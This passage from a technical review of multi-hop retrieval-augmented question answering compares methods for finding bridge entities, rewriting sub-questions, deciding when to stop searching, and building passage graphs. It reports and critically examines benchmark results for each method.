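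A reward for the final answer also doesn't directly show which query helped. If the model finds Temple's passage but then misreads it, training discourages the good query along with the bad answer. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (November 2026) introduces TriGRPO, a method for assigning credit more precisely. The table gives TriGRPO's average accuracy on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, a small set of two-hop questions.

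| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 11.3% | 31.8% |
| Strongest earlier method (GiGPO) | 25.1% | 37.6% |
| TriGRPO | 26.6% | 38.3% |

TriGRPO's lead over GRPO was about twice as large on these benchmarks as on single-hop questions, which fits the idea that assigning credit matters more when an answer takes several searches. Its lead over the strongest earlier method was much smaller, at 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger.

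Answer accuracy still doesn't measure whether a policy found the missing entity. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) distinguishes "bridge retrieval", which finds intermediate entities, from "answer retrieval", which finds the final evidence. A model trained on the fact that Temple was Chief of Protocol could earn the full reward without either kind of retrieval.

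## What goes wrong between one search and the next?

Between two searches, an iterative system has to read the results, work out what is still missing and write a query for it. A mistake in any of these affects every later step. For example, if the system takes the wrong name from the first-hop passage, it then searches for the wrong second-hop passage.

Even small error rates compound over several steps. Suppose each step succeeds 85% of the time when the steps before it have succeeded. The system then completes 72% of two-step chains, 61% of three-step chains (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) and 52% of four-step chains. At 95% per step, it would complete 86% of three-step chains.

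### The sub-question leaves out the entity

Many systems split a question into sub-questions before they search. The bridge entity may still be unidentified at that point, so the language model writes something like "What was the home city of this author?" A search engine can't determine from that sub-question which author to look for. *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this example, in which the search returned irrelevant text and the system missed the right answer, Vienna. The paper calls the problem "lost-in-retrieval".

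To measure it, they sampled 300 questions from each of MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA and compared the searches for the first two sub-questions. Recall@2 was 18.29% lower on average for the second. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative fall, but their more detailed results point to a relative fall:

| Recall@2 | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
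| First sub-question | 55.5% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Second sub-question, as first written | 40.9% | 49.9% | 49.2% |
| Second sub-question, rewritten | 58.8% | 54.3% | 61.8% |

The second sub-question scores an average of 9.2 percentage points lower than the first, a relative fall of about 17%. The difference between that figure and 18.29% could come from passage length, since the first experiment used several lengths.

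The last row shows the effect of ChainRAG, the system Zhu and colleagues built to solve the problem. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions, usually two at most.
2. The system searches for the first sub-question, and the model answers it from the results.
3. The system checks the next sub-question for words such as "this", "it" and "they".
4. If it finds one, the model rewrites the sub-question using the earlier sub-questions and their answers.
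5. The system searches with the new wording and continues until no sub-questions are left.

One MuSiQue question asks which region contains John Phan's birthplace, and identifies the country only as that of S-Fone, a mobile phone operator. Both versions of the system found that Phan was born in Da Nang, Vietnam. Without rewriting, the next sub-question asked where in S-Fone "this place" was. The search returned a passage about the company, and the system answered with the city where S-Fone was founded. With rewriting, the sub-question was "In which region of S-Fone is Da Nang, Vietnam located?" It still treated S-Fone as a place, but the name Da Nang was enough to find the passage about the South Central Coast.

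Rewriting matters most when one sub-question depends on another. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions per benchmark, removing it lowered F1 from 50.5 to 38.2 on MuSiQue and from 60.7 to 55.2 on HotpotQA, but only from 62.6 to 59.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that split into two parallel sub-questions.

The repair can fail when a sub-question refers to the missing entity without a pronoun. A check for pronouns would miss "When was the director born?", for example. The repair can also fail when the model couldn't answer the earlier sub-question, because it has no name to insert. In that case, ChainRAG adds a summary of the earlier search results to the evidence for the next sub-question, but the query itself still lacks the name. According to Lee and Lim, ChainRAG recovers the missing entity 79.3% of the time.

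DER-RAG avoids the need for rewriting, because the model puts each answer into the next sub-question while writing it. When Lee and Lim compared this with writing every sub-question in advance, they also tested ChainRAG's rewriting on the same simple system. The table gives F1:

| When the entity's name goes into the sub-question | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never: all sub-questions written in advance | 39.4 | 59.2 | 65.7 |
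| Afterward: ChainRAG's rewriting | 45.4 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| While writing: DER-RAG | 49.9 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

On MuSiQue, rewriting gained a little over half as much as writing the sub-questions in sequence, but the differences on HotpotQA are small enough to be due to chance.

Lee and Lim also replaced ChainRAG's rewriting step with their own method. F1 rose on all three benchmarks, for example from 50.5 to 54.0 on MuSiQue and from 62.6 to 68.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The scores for the unmodified ChainRAG are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, so they seem to come from that earlier paper. But the modified version also beats the scores Lee and Lim got when they ran ChainRAG themselves elsewhere in their study.

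DER-RAG still sets the number of sub-questions before it searches. It planned two sub-questions for 187 of the 200 MuSiQue questions and one for the other 13. About a third of the questions in the full benchmark have three or four hops. If the sample is similar, many of DER-RAG's sub-questions must have covered more than one hop, which again leaves a bridge entity unnamed.

### Bad plans and forgotten facts

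Kang and Li describe four kinds of error in iterative systems. They give examples but no counts, so it isn't clear which is the most common.

**Planning errors** happen when a system decides on its steps too early. One question asks who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. LogicRAG, which plans its sub-questions before answering any of them, generated one about the label of the theme's composer. It never searched for the guitarist, so it named the owner of the wrong label.

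**Dependency errors** occur when a system runs the steps in the wrong order. For the question about Greyhound buses and the performer of *Darlings*, LogicRAG searched for the city where "the performer" formed without first identifying the performer. It retrieved passages about bands from other cities and never searched for the performer.

**Rewriting errors** happen when the system has an answer but doesn't insert it correctly into the next sub-question. The sub-question may keep a placeholder where the name should be, or the model may insert the wrong name. ChainRAG and newer systems such as Hi-Q carry this risk because both rewrite sub-questions as answers arrive.

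**Tracking errors** happen when the system loses a fact it has already found. IRCoT, which keeps its passages and reasoning in one growing prompt, retrieved all three gold passages for the *Darlings* question and wrote that the band was based in Toronto. It then used a passage about Greyhound in Philadelphia and answered with the terminal there.

### One sub-question at a time

DeFT-RAG, the system Kang and Li propose, tries to avoid these errors by giving the language model less to do at once. The model writes a sub-question, answers a question from passages, or answers the original question from a table of known facts:

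q_(t+1) = LLM_sub(Q, F_t)

a = LLM_ans(q, P)

â = LLM_fin(Q, F)

Here Q is the original question, P is a set of selected passages, and F_t is the table after t steps. A smaller model with 4 billion parameters makes the yes/no decisions. Kang and Li call it the decision model and trained it on questions from the three benchmarks' training sets. The full procedure is:

1. Retrieve ten passages for Q. If the decision model gives at least a 70% probability that they contain all the evidence, answer Q from the relevant ones and stop.
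2. Otherwise, start with an empty table.
3. Have the language model read Q and the table and write one sub-question that names everything it asks about.
4. Retrieve ten passages for the sub-question, keep at most five that the decision model considers relevant, and have the language model answer from them.
5. Add the sub-question and its answer to the table. If there is no answer, record the failure so that the model won't ask the same thing again.
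6. Have the decision model judge whether the table contains enough to answer Q. If the probability is at least 50%, answer from the table. If not, return to step 3, for up to six steps in total.
7. If the table is still incomplete, retrieve 20 passages for Q and answer from the relevant ones.

The first threshold is stricter because the system will probably get a multi-step question wrong if it tries to answer it directly. A simple question that goes through the loop can still get the right answer, only more slowly.

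One question is when a city elected its first black mayor, given that the city is the headquarters of the company that makes Barton Premium Blend, a whiskey. DeFT-RAG first looked up who makes the whiskey (Sazerac Company), then where that company has its headquarters (New Orleans), and then when New Orleans elected its first black mayor (the 1970s). Self-Ask looked for the headquarters without first identifying the maker, got Bardstown, Kentucky, and ended with "Information not available".

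With GPT-4o-mini, a second model judged 62.9% of DeFT-RAG's answers on MuSiQue correct, compared with 57.7% for Hi-Q, the best of 13 other systems. On HotpotQA the figures were 87.4% and 84.0%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DeFT-RAG and Self-Ask were nearly tied, at 85.2% and 84.9%.

These results don't show how much each part of DeFT-RAG contributes. Kang and Li tested it without its passage filter and without the extra training of the decision model, but not with sub-questions planned in advance. The DER-RAG comparison is better evidence for writing sub-questions one at a time, because everything else stayed the same. One of DeFT-RAG's rules also seems to suit the 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmark. It always sends questions with keywords for relatives such as grandparents and in-laws to the loop, and the benchmark's inference questions are about such relatives.

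DeFT-RAG can still generate sub-questions that are too complex, especially for bridge-comparison questions. When the question was whether *Airheads* or *Return to Cabin by the Lake* has the older director, it found the director of *Airheads* and his date of birth. Its next sub-question was about the date of birth of the other film's director, whom it had not yet identified, and got no answer. On bridge-comparison questions, 38% of such nested sub-questions got no answer, compared with 4% of sub-questions about a single relation.

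DeFT-RAG's short table kept the language model's input to an average of 1,569 tokens per question, compared with 6,140 for Self-Ask and 13,928 for Hi-Q. But DeFT-RAG was slower than Self-Ask, with a median answer time of 9.9 seconds against 6.8. Calls to the decision model took about 60 to 70% of the average time, and a faster hosted model cut the median to 5.0 seconds with similar accuracy.

When a sub-question names everything it refers to, its answer can also be reused. "Where is Sazerac Company's headquarters?" has the same answer whichever whiskey the user first asked about. DeFT-RAG stored its answers while working through 1,000 MuSiQue questions and could reuse them for 23.1% of sub-questions. This reduced language model calls by 12.9% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

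### Knowing what is missing and when to stop

If a system stops searching too early, it answers from an incomplete chain of evidence. Extra searches after it has enough evidence use more compute and return more distractors. For the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?", a first search might show that Chris Columbus directed the film but not where he was born. The system should identify his birthplace as the missing fact and search for it, because a general query about the film would mostly return the same passages.

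Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, train a small model to make this judgment. Before each search, the judge reads the question q and the evidence collected so far, C_t, and produces two things:

y_t = (s_t, G_t)

The first, s_t, is true if the evidence is sufficient. The second, G_t, is a list of gaps. Each gap has a category (such as bridge entity, attribute or relation), a target entity, a slot for the missing property and a short description. For the *Home Alone* question, the category could be "attribute", the target "Chris Columbus" and the slot "country of birth". The system adds the target and slot to the original question to form its next query. It retrieves up to six passages, and a language model picks out the useful sentences. The loop ends when s_t is true or after four searches, and then the reader answers.

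The judge must base its decision on the collected evidence, not on facts it learned in training. To train it, Li and colleagues ran the system on training questions and saved the evidence collected at each stage, including irrelevant text. GPT-4o-mini then labeled each stage as sufficient or insufficient and listed the gaps. The judge, a model with 3 billion parameters, learned to reproduce these labels.

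They tested the parts on HotpotQA, with BM25 search and an 8-billion-parameter reader:

| Version | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Untrained judge | 39.2 | 50.8 |
| Whole passages instead of selected sentences | 39.5 | 52.5 |
| No judge | 27.5 | 37.6 |

The judge is clearly the most important part, but removing it takes away both the stopping decision and the description of the gap, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters more. Replacing the target and slot with a free-text description lowered EM by only 1.8 points, so the description's format seems to matter little.

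In a test with GPT-4o-mini as reader, Li and colleagues found that the judge rejected complete evidence (31.60% of all questions) more often than it accepted incomplete evidence (6.44%). They counted evidence as complete if the system had retrieved both gold passages. Some of the rejections may have been right, because the system could have retrieved a gold passage but failed to select the sentence it needed. Still, the 31.60% is a share of all questions, and many of them had no complete chain, so the judge must have rejected well over 31.60% of the complete chains.

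Deciding better when to stop can't make up for weak searches. In the main experiment, S2G-RAG found both gold passages for 52.7% of HotpotQA questions, even though it could retrieve up to 24. GoldEn Retriever found both for 61% in 2019 with ten. The search engines differed, and GoldEn's gave extra weight to matching titles, which may explain some of the gap. S2G-RAG's F1 score rose quickly over the first few searches and then leveled off, so allowing more than four searches would probably add little.

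Kang and Li used AUC to measure how well DeFT-RAG's decision model separates cases where it has enough facts from cases where it doesn't.

| Decision | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the facts in the table enough? | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.845 |
| Do the passages contain all the evidence? | 0.933 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Is this passage relevant? | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Judging whether the facts are enough is the hardest of the three decisions on every benchmark. Training the model to make this judgment barely improved its performance on MuSiQue, where its AUC was already 0.903 before training. The HotpotQA figure is less certain because it is based on only 167 cases and the benchmark has no answers for the intermediate steps. Kang and Li instead counted the facts as sufficient if the passages they came from included all the gold passages.

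Two of DeFT-RAG's wrong answers show the effect of each kind of mistake. One question was when Barcelona signed the player to whom people compared Messi. DeFT-RAG correctly identified Diego Maradona but then searched for his date of birth. The decision model accepted these facts as enough, and the system gave the wrong date. For the question about *Airheads*, DeFT-RAG eventually found both directors and both dates of birth. The decision model didn't accept this complete set, so the system ran out of steps and fell back on a search with the original question. It answered *Airheads*, although the table showed that the other director was older.

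Such decisions probably aren't the main cause of DeFT-RAG's errors. Of 148 wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, Kang and Li attributed about 19 to the decision model. Most of the others came from the language model, which wrote nested sub-questions or misread correct passages.

Another way to find the gaps is to build a graph of the facts. In *KGEIR*, Sun and Kazakov (2025) use a language model to extract entities and relations from the question and the retrieved passages. For "What nationality was James Henry Miller's wife?", the graph must include Miller's wife and her nationality. If either is missing, the system searches for it, retrieving five paragraphs per round for at most three rounds. On average, KGEIR's exact match was about the same as the best earlier system's in the comparison (55.6% against 55.1%). Sun and Kazakov didn't test the stopping decision separately.

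### More searches bring more distractors

Every extra search can add irrelevant passages as well as the missing one. *Beyond Static Retrieval* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied this by adding iterative search to systems that retrieve passages through a graph or tree built from the corpus. Adding IRCoT to HippoRAG 2, a graph-based system, raised recall@5 from 0.744 to 0.789 and recall@10 from 0.831 to 0.888.

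Answers to bridge questions improved most. Answers to simple comparison questions improved little or not at all and sometimes got slightly worse, which Guo and colleagues attribute to noise from unnecessary searches. Exact match with HippoRAG 2 rose from 35.5% to 40.3% on MuSiQue and from 60.7% to 66.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only from 58.1% to 59.5% on HotpotQA. A second round helped considerably, but a third added little.

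Giving the reader a longer list is a poor substitute for a better ranking. HippoRAG 2 had a recall of about 0.95 in its top 100, so it was finding most of the gold passages but ranking many of them too low. When Guo and colleagues passed more of the list to the reader, the added noise eventually outweighed the added evidence. Kang and Li similarly found that, on 92 MuSiQue questions that one search could answer, taking ten passages instead of five raised full-chain coverage from 62% to 88% but accuracy only from 62% to 63%.

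S2G-RAG cuts the extra text by keeping only selected sentences. On HotpotQA, the full passages it retrieved were about 4.5 to 6.4 times as long as the sentences it kept. Keeping the full passages lowered exact match and made the system slower. Selection can therefore help if it keeps the evidence the question needs.

### When a filter removes the second-hop passage

Some RAG systems check each retrieved passage and discard those that don't seem to support an answer. Kumar tested a common form of this check. It turns the question into a statement, so "Who directed Inception?" becomes "a person directed Inception". An entailment model then estimates whether each passage supports the statement.

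This works badly for multi-hop questions because no single passage supports the whole statement. For Kiss and Tell, the statement would be roughly that a woman who played Corliss Archer held a government position. The passage about the film doesn't mention the position, and the passage about Shirley Temple doesn't mention Corliss Archer, so the check can reject both.

Kumar tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all five retrieved passages, with only those that passed the check, and with only the gold passages. The table shows the exact-match scores.

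| Passages given to the model | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 47.0 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| Those that passed the check | 33.6 | 27.8 | 9.7 |
| Gold passages only | 55.0 | 42.2 | 40.9 |

Filtering lowered exact match by 13.4, 6.2 and 11.2 points. On average the filter kept 1.2 of the five passages, and the share of gold passages that reached the model fell from 92% to 46% on HotpotQA. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much, because even the most permissive setting let through only 16% of the HotpotQA gold passages that contained the answer.

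Two controls support this explanation. On SQuAD, a benchmark whose questions each need one passage, the same check separated gold passages from distractors with an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.643 on HotpotQA. When Kumar combined passages in pairs and filled in the correct answer, the entailment model gave two gold passages an average score of 0.540, while one gold passage with a distractor scored 0.127, even though the text was longer.

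The natural repair is to check each passage against the current sub-question. MuSiQue provides the correct sub-questions, so Kumar could measure how well the check would then identify the passage for a later hop:

| What the check uses | AUC for later hops |
|---|---|
| Original question | 0.546 |
| Sub-question written by a model from the question alone | 0.533 |
| Sub-question written by a model that also sees the top passage | 0.637 |
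| Correct sub-question | 0.840 |

The correct sub-question makes a large difference, but it already contains the right answers to earlier hops, which a real system has to find. Sub-questions written by a 7-billion-parameter model achieved only 31% of the possible improvement. They helped when the top retrieved passage was a gold passage (an AUC of 0.661), but when that passage was wrong, the AUC was 0.546, no better than with the original question.

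It also helped only with short chains. The AUC was 0.710 for two-hop questions but about 0.56 for three and four hops, while the correct sub-questions stayed above 0.80 throughout. Kumar asked the model for just one follow-up question, and when several hops remain, it isn't clear which question the model should write. Writing one sub-question per hop might work better, but this hasn't been tested.

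A higher AUC might not lead to better answers. Kumar also tried scoring passages in pairs, which gave an AUC of 0.811 on HotpotQA. The top-scoring pair was the correct one only 44.4% of the time, and the answers were no better than without a filter. The check based on sub-questions was never tested this way.

Two other systems show that selection can improve answers when the model judging a passage has more context. Guo and colleagues have a language model compare the candidate passages with the reasoning so far and rank those that fit first. On MuSiQue, with passages organized in a tree of summaries, this raised exact match from 36.6% to 39.9%.

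DeFT-RAG's decision model selects passages by checking them against the current sub-question, or against the original question when the system tries to answer directly. Replacing this selection with the top five passages lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on MuSiQue, 3.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5.3 on HotpotQA. Each benchmark had 300 questions, and only the HotpotQA drop was statistically significant.

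On HotpotQA, most of that loss came from questions that DeFT-RAG answered directly, so a filter based on the original question can work. The difference from the filter Kumar tested is probably that the decision model sees all ten passages at once. It can use the film's passage to link Temple to Corliss Archer, and then identify the passage about Temple as relevant. Kang and Li also trained the model to keep passages that supply a linking fact. The training questions came from the same three benchmarks, so the model may be less reliable on other kinds of questions.

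## Can the passage be reached without a language model call at every hop?

A system can often find the second-hop passage of a two-hop question without calling a language model at every hop. For longer chains, methods that search repeatedly still find more of the evidence.

Iterative methods usually need at least one language model call per hop, and each call adds delay. Kang and Li timed several of these methods with GPT-4o-mini on three benchmarks. A single search followed by an answer took one call and a median of 2.4 seconds. IRCoT averaged 3.0 calls and took 4.6 seconds, and Self-Ask averaged 6.3 calls and took 6.8 seconds. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a much wider gap in *EfficientRAG*. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 MuSiQue questions and measured 2.5 seconds for a single search and 27.5 for Self-Ask. The model can also name the wrong entity at each call,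 and an early mistake affects every later search.

A system can avoid most of these calls in four main ways: linking the passages in a graph beforehand, writing the combined facts beforehand, updating the query with a small model, or having a language model guess the bridge entity before the first search.

### Linking passages in a graph

HippoRAG 2, the system Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built, does most of its language model work before anyone asks a question:

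1. A language model reads each passage and extracts triples, such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello). The names and phrases become nodes in a graph, and each triple becomes a link between two nodes.
2. The system links phrases with very similar embeddings. It also adds a node for every passage and links it to the phrases that came from it.
3. When a question arrives, an embedding model finds the five triples most similar to it, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones.
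4. The phrases in the remaining triples, at most five, become starting points. Every passage also gets a small starting weight based on its similarity to the question.
5. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank spreads a score from the starting points through the graph, and the system returns the highest-scoring passages.

Retrieval therefore takes one language model call, however many hops the question has.

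Personalized PageRank is a variant of the algorithm that originally powered Google's search engine. It imagines a walker who moves along random links and regularly jumps back to the start. A node's score is the long-run probability of finding the walker there, as *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains:

p = (1 − d) · s + d · W · p

Here p lists the scores of all nodes, s gives the starting weights, and W divides each node's score equally among its neighbors. The damping factor d is the probability that the walker continues instead of jumping back. *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.85 as its typical value.

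For example, a triple from the film's passage links the phrase "Corliss Archer" to the phrase "Shirley Temple", which is linked to the passage about Temple because that passage contains her name. The walker starts at "Corliss Archer", which appears in the question.

| Step | "Corliss Archer" | "Shirley Temple" | Temple's passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 0.128 | 0.361 |
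| Long run | 0.345 | 0.459 | 0.195 |

In step 2, the "Shirley Temple" node passes 42.5% of its 0.85 to each of two neighbors, so each receives 0.85 × 0.425 = 0.361. "Corliss Archer" also gets 0.15 from walkers who jump back. In the long run, Temple's passage scores 0.195, while BM25 gave it zero.

The score falls with distance. A second bridge entity in the line would cut the passage's score to 0.101. The score also falls when an entity has many links. If "Shirley Temple" had 20 neighbors instead of two, none with other links, her passage would score 0.020.

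HippoRAG 2 doesn't always need the walk to find the first bridge entity. For the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?", the best-matching triple already contains his birthplace, Montebello, which becomes a starting point for the walk. The passage about Montebello, which names Rockland County, ranked third. A plain embedding search put the passage about Hort first, followed by passages about Horton Park and Hertfordshire.

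Matching the question to triples greatly improves recall on two of the three benchmarks. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues instead started the walk only from entities named in the question, recall@5 fell from 0.747 to 0.538 on MuSiQue and from 0.963 to 0.788 on HotpotQA, but hardly changed on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Removing the language model's filter had a much smaller effect. Recall fell by 1.7 points on MuSiQue and 0.9 on HotpotQA and rose by 0.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the system could skip that call with little loss of recall.

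The table compares HippoRAG 2 with a search that uses the same embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, but no graph. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers.

| Benchmark | Recall@5, embeddings | Recall@5, HippoRAG 2 | F1, embeddings | F1, HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.697 | 0.747 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.765 | 0.904 | 61.5 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | 0.945 | 0.963 | 75.3 | 75.5 |

The graph helps most on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its questions come from database triples, so a phrase such as "the director of the film" closely matches the triples that HippoRAG 2 extracts.

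When the system fails, the graph usually contains the missing link. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions with an incomplete chain. In 98 of them, the starting phrases or their direct neighbors included something from the gold passages. In half of them, at least half of the starting phrases appeared in gold passages, but the walk didn't bring every gold passage into the top five.

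In Kang and Li's tests, building the graph took an average of 18,391 language model calls and 10.7 million tokens per corpus. HippoRAG 2 then used about 5,600 fewer tokens per question than IRCoT, so it would take roughly 1,900 questions to save as many tokens as building the graph used. At the same rate per passage, a graph of all Wikipedia introductions would use about 6 billion tokens, and offsetting them would take about a million questions.

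LinearRAG builds its graph without a language model. A small program finds the names in each sentence, and the graph records which sentences and passages contain each name. It doesn't store relations such as "born in". When a question arrives, scores spread from the names in the question to other names:

a_t = max(Mᵀ(σ ⊙ (M · a_(t−1))), a_(t−1))

Here a_t holds the score of every name after t rounds, M records which sentence mentions which name, σ holds each sentence's similarity to the question, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A name therefore passes its score to other names in the same sentence, and more of it if the sentence resembles the question. The system drops names with low scores, needs at most about four rounds, and then ranks passages with Personalized PageRank.

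One question asks for the nationality of the husband of Beatrice I, Countess of Burgundy. A sentence about Beatrice led LinearRAG to Frederick Barbarossa, and a sentence about Barbarossa led it to Germany. HippoRAG 2 answered "French" instead.

In their own tests, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues found that LinearRAG indexed the 2WikiMultiHopQA pool in 250 seconds, compared with 1,147 for HippoRAG 2. A search took 0.09 seconds with LinearRAG and 1.69 with HippoRAG 2. On that benchmark, a language model judge accepted 63.7% of LinearRAG's answers, 55.0% of HippoRAG 2's and 43.0% of those from a single embedding search. On MuSiQue the figures were closer, at 37.0%, 35.0% and 29.6%.

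### Writing the combined fact in advance

A link between two documents doesn't depend on the question, so a system can also write it down beforehand. IndexRAG, which Bao and Shi introduced in March 2026, does this in four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts and entities in each document.
2. The system selects the entities that appear in at least two documents and at most ten.
3. For each one, the model reads the facts about it from up to five documents and writes "bridging facts", which combine information from two or more of them.
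4. The system stores the bridging facts in the same index as the facts from single documents. A search returns ten items, of which at most three are bridging facts.

For the question about where the director of *Aylwin* was born, the ideal bridging fact would be "The director of the film Aylwin was born in Weston-super-Mare". IndexRAG instead retrieved two facts, one linking the director, Henry Edwards, to *Aylwin* and another film, and one giving his birthplace. These were less direct but still enough for the reader to answer correctly.

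IndexRAG averaged an F1 of 51.7 across three benchmarks, compared with 47.1 for single-pass retrieval and 54.1 for HippoRAG 2. On MuSiQue, an IndexRAG search took 0.30 seconds, compared with 0.29 for single-pass retrieval and 3.13 for HippoRAG 2.

Bridging facts account for only part of the gain on HotpotQA, where replacing the original text with lists of facts raised F1 from 63.6 to 67.2 and adding bridging facts raised it another 1.7 points. On MuSiQue, the lists made almost no difference, and the bridging facts added 4.3 points.

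Adding bridging facts lowered recall@10 on MuSiQue from 62.0% to 52.8%, because they displaced original documents from the top ten, but exact match rose from 18.1% to 22.4%. The bridging facts contained information the reader needed, although the benchmark doesn't count them as gold passages. Full-chain coverage would underrate IndexRAG for the same reason. When Bao and Shi kept the facts in the index but removed them from the reader's input, F1 fell to 29.1, slightly below single-pass retrieval's 29.9.

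Most bridging facts join only two documents, so they help less with longer chains. On MuSiQue, they raised F1 by 5.4 points on two-hop questions and 4.5 on three-hop questions, but lowered it by 0.2 on four-hop questions.

The method may also be harder to use on a large corpus. Ten documents that mention an entity form 45 pairs, but 100 documents form 4,950. The system keeps this number down by ignoring common entities that exceed the limit of ten documents. Shirley Temple would probably exceed it across all of Wikipedia, so the system would write no bridging facts about her.

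### Updating the query with a small model

EfficientRAG still searches repeatedly, but it writes its queries with two small models of about 300 million parameters each. The Labeler marks the useful words in a retrieved passage and decides whether the passage is worth following up. The Filter then picks words from the question and the marked text to form the next query. GoldEn Retriever builds its queries in a similar way.

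For the question "How large is the shopping mall where KGOT radio station has its studios?", EfficientRAG's Labeler marks "KGOT, in the Dimond Center" in the first-hop passage, and its Filter produces "How large is Dimond Center?" A large language model created the training examples, but when answering a question, the system calls one only to write the answer. On the 200 MuSiQue questions, EfficientRAG took 3.6 seconds per question, about an eighth of Self-Ask's time.

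TreeHop does not write a query at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TreeHop*, trained a model with 180 million parameters to compute the next query's embedding from two existing ones:

q_(r+1) = q_r − Forget(q_r, c_r) + Update(q_r, c_r)

Here q_r is the query's embedding in round r, and c_r is the embedding of a passage it retrieved. The Forget term removes the part of the question that the passage has answered, and the Update term adds new information from the passage. Both terms give each number in the embedding its own weight:

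Forget(q, c) = softmax(Q_f(q) ⊙ K_f(c)) ⊙ V_f(q)

Update(q, c) = softmax(Q_u(q) ⊙ K_u(c)) ⊙ V_u(c)

Q, K and V are transformations that the model learns separately for each term, and the softmax function turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the question is "Who is Donald Trump's grandfather?" and the first passage names Fred Trump as Donald's father. The new embedding should move from "Donald Trump" towards "Fred Trump", so that the next search finds the passage about Fred's father.

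TreeHop creates a new query from each retrieved passage, so five passages lead to five searches and up to 25 results. It keeps the five best and drops any already found in an earlier round.

The table compares both systems with single-pass retrieval and ITER-RETGEN, which uses an 8-billion-parameter model to draft answers. All four used the same embedding model. The times cover retrieval only. The 2WikiMultiHopQA test leaves out plain comparison questions.

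| Method | HotpotQA recall | 2Wiki recall | MuSiQue recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, 5 passages | 68.3% | 49.3% | 45.4% | 0.002 |
| Single search, 10 passages | 71.2% | 53.2% | 49.8% | 0.003 |
| ITER-RETGEN, two rounds | 73.0% | 59.2% | 52.8% | 4.7–4.9 |
| EfficientRAG | 71.8% | 60.5% | 46.9% | 2.8–2.9 |
| TreeHop, two rounds | 73.6% | 62.7% | 52.0% | 0.11–0.12 |

TreeHop had about the same recall as ITER-RETGEN in roughly a fortieth of the time. The tenth of a second it adds would hardly be noticeable, since the reader model takes a second or more to answer. The comparison is less fair to EfficientRAG, which returned only four to six passages per question, while TreeHop and ITER-RETGEN returned nine or ten.

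Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report full-chain coverage, and those figures are slightly inconsistent with the ones in the table. Each HotpotQA question has two gold passages, so together the figures imply that taking ten passages instead of five increased the share of questions with no gold passage retrieved from about 7% to 8%, which is impossible.

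Without the Update term, TreeHop's recall fell to that of a single search with five passages. Removing the rule that keeps only five new results per round raised recall on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 62.7% to 77.2% but almost doubled the number of passages. TreeHop therefore finds many second-hop passages that it ranks too low to keep.

Both systems have trouble with MuSiQue. In their own tests, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues measured EfficientRAG's recall at 81.8% on HotpotQA and 84.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but only 49.5% on MuSiQue. That is slightly below the recall of a single search with ten passages. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is combining the query with one passage at a time, but some MuSiQue questions need facts from several passages to form the next query.

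### Guessing the bridge entity from memory

A language model may be able to guess the bridge entity's name from its training data before the first search, and the system can add the guess to the query. This takes one extra model call, however many hops the question has. Bao and Shi cite a related method in which the model writes a hypothetical answer and the system uses that as the query.

Guessing the bridge entity works best when the model can generate its name but not the correct answer, as with the model that named Shirley Temple from memory but got her government post wrong. A search for her name would have found the right post.

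A wrong guess can send the search to the wrong person. If a system had searched for Eleanor Powell, GPT-3's wrong guess for the tap dancer in *My Feet Keep Dancing*, it would have found passages about a real dancer, and the reader might not have detected the mistake. Searching with the original question as well is safer because it keeps a wrong guess from pushing out the first-hop passage.

Scores without retrieval roughly indicate how much information a model can supply from its training. In Kang and Li's tests, a judge accepted 52.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on HotpotQA, 41.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 23.9% on MuSiQue when the model was given no documents. The model may be able to name the bridge entity more often than that, because a correct answer usually requires the rest of the chain too. But some of the correct answers are probably guesses, especially on comparison questions.

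Memory is much less useful for obscure or private information, and a model can't recall a name that appears only in a company's internal files. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also tested LV-Eval, a benchmark that replaces keywords and phrases so that models can't rely on memory. Without documents, Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 6.0 on LV-Eval, compared with 47.3 on HotpotQA. Memory accounts for only part of this difference, because LV-Eval is hard even with retrieval, where the best F1 was 12.9.

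### Coverage by number of hops

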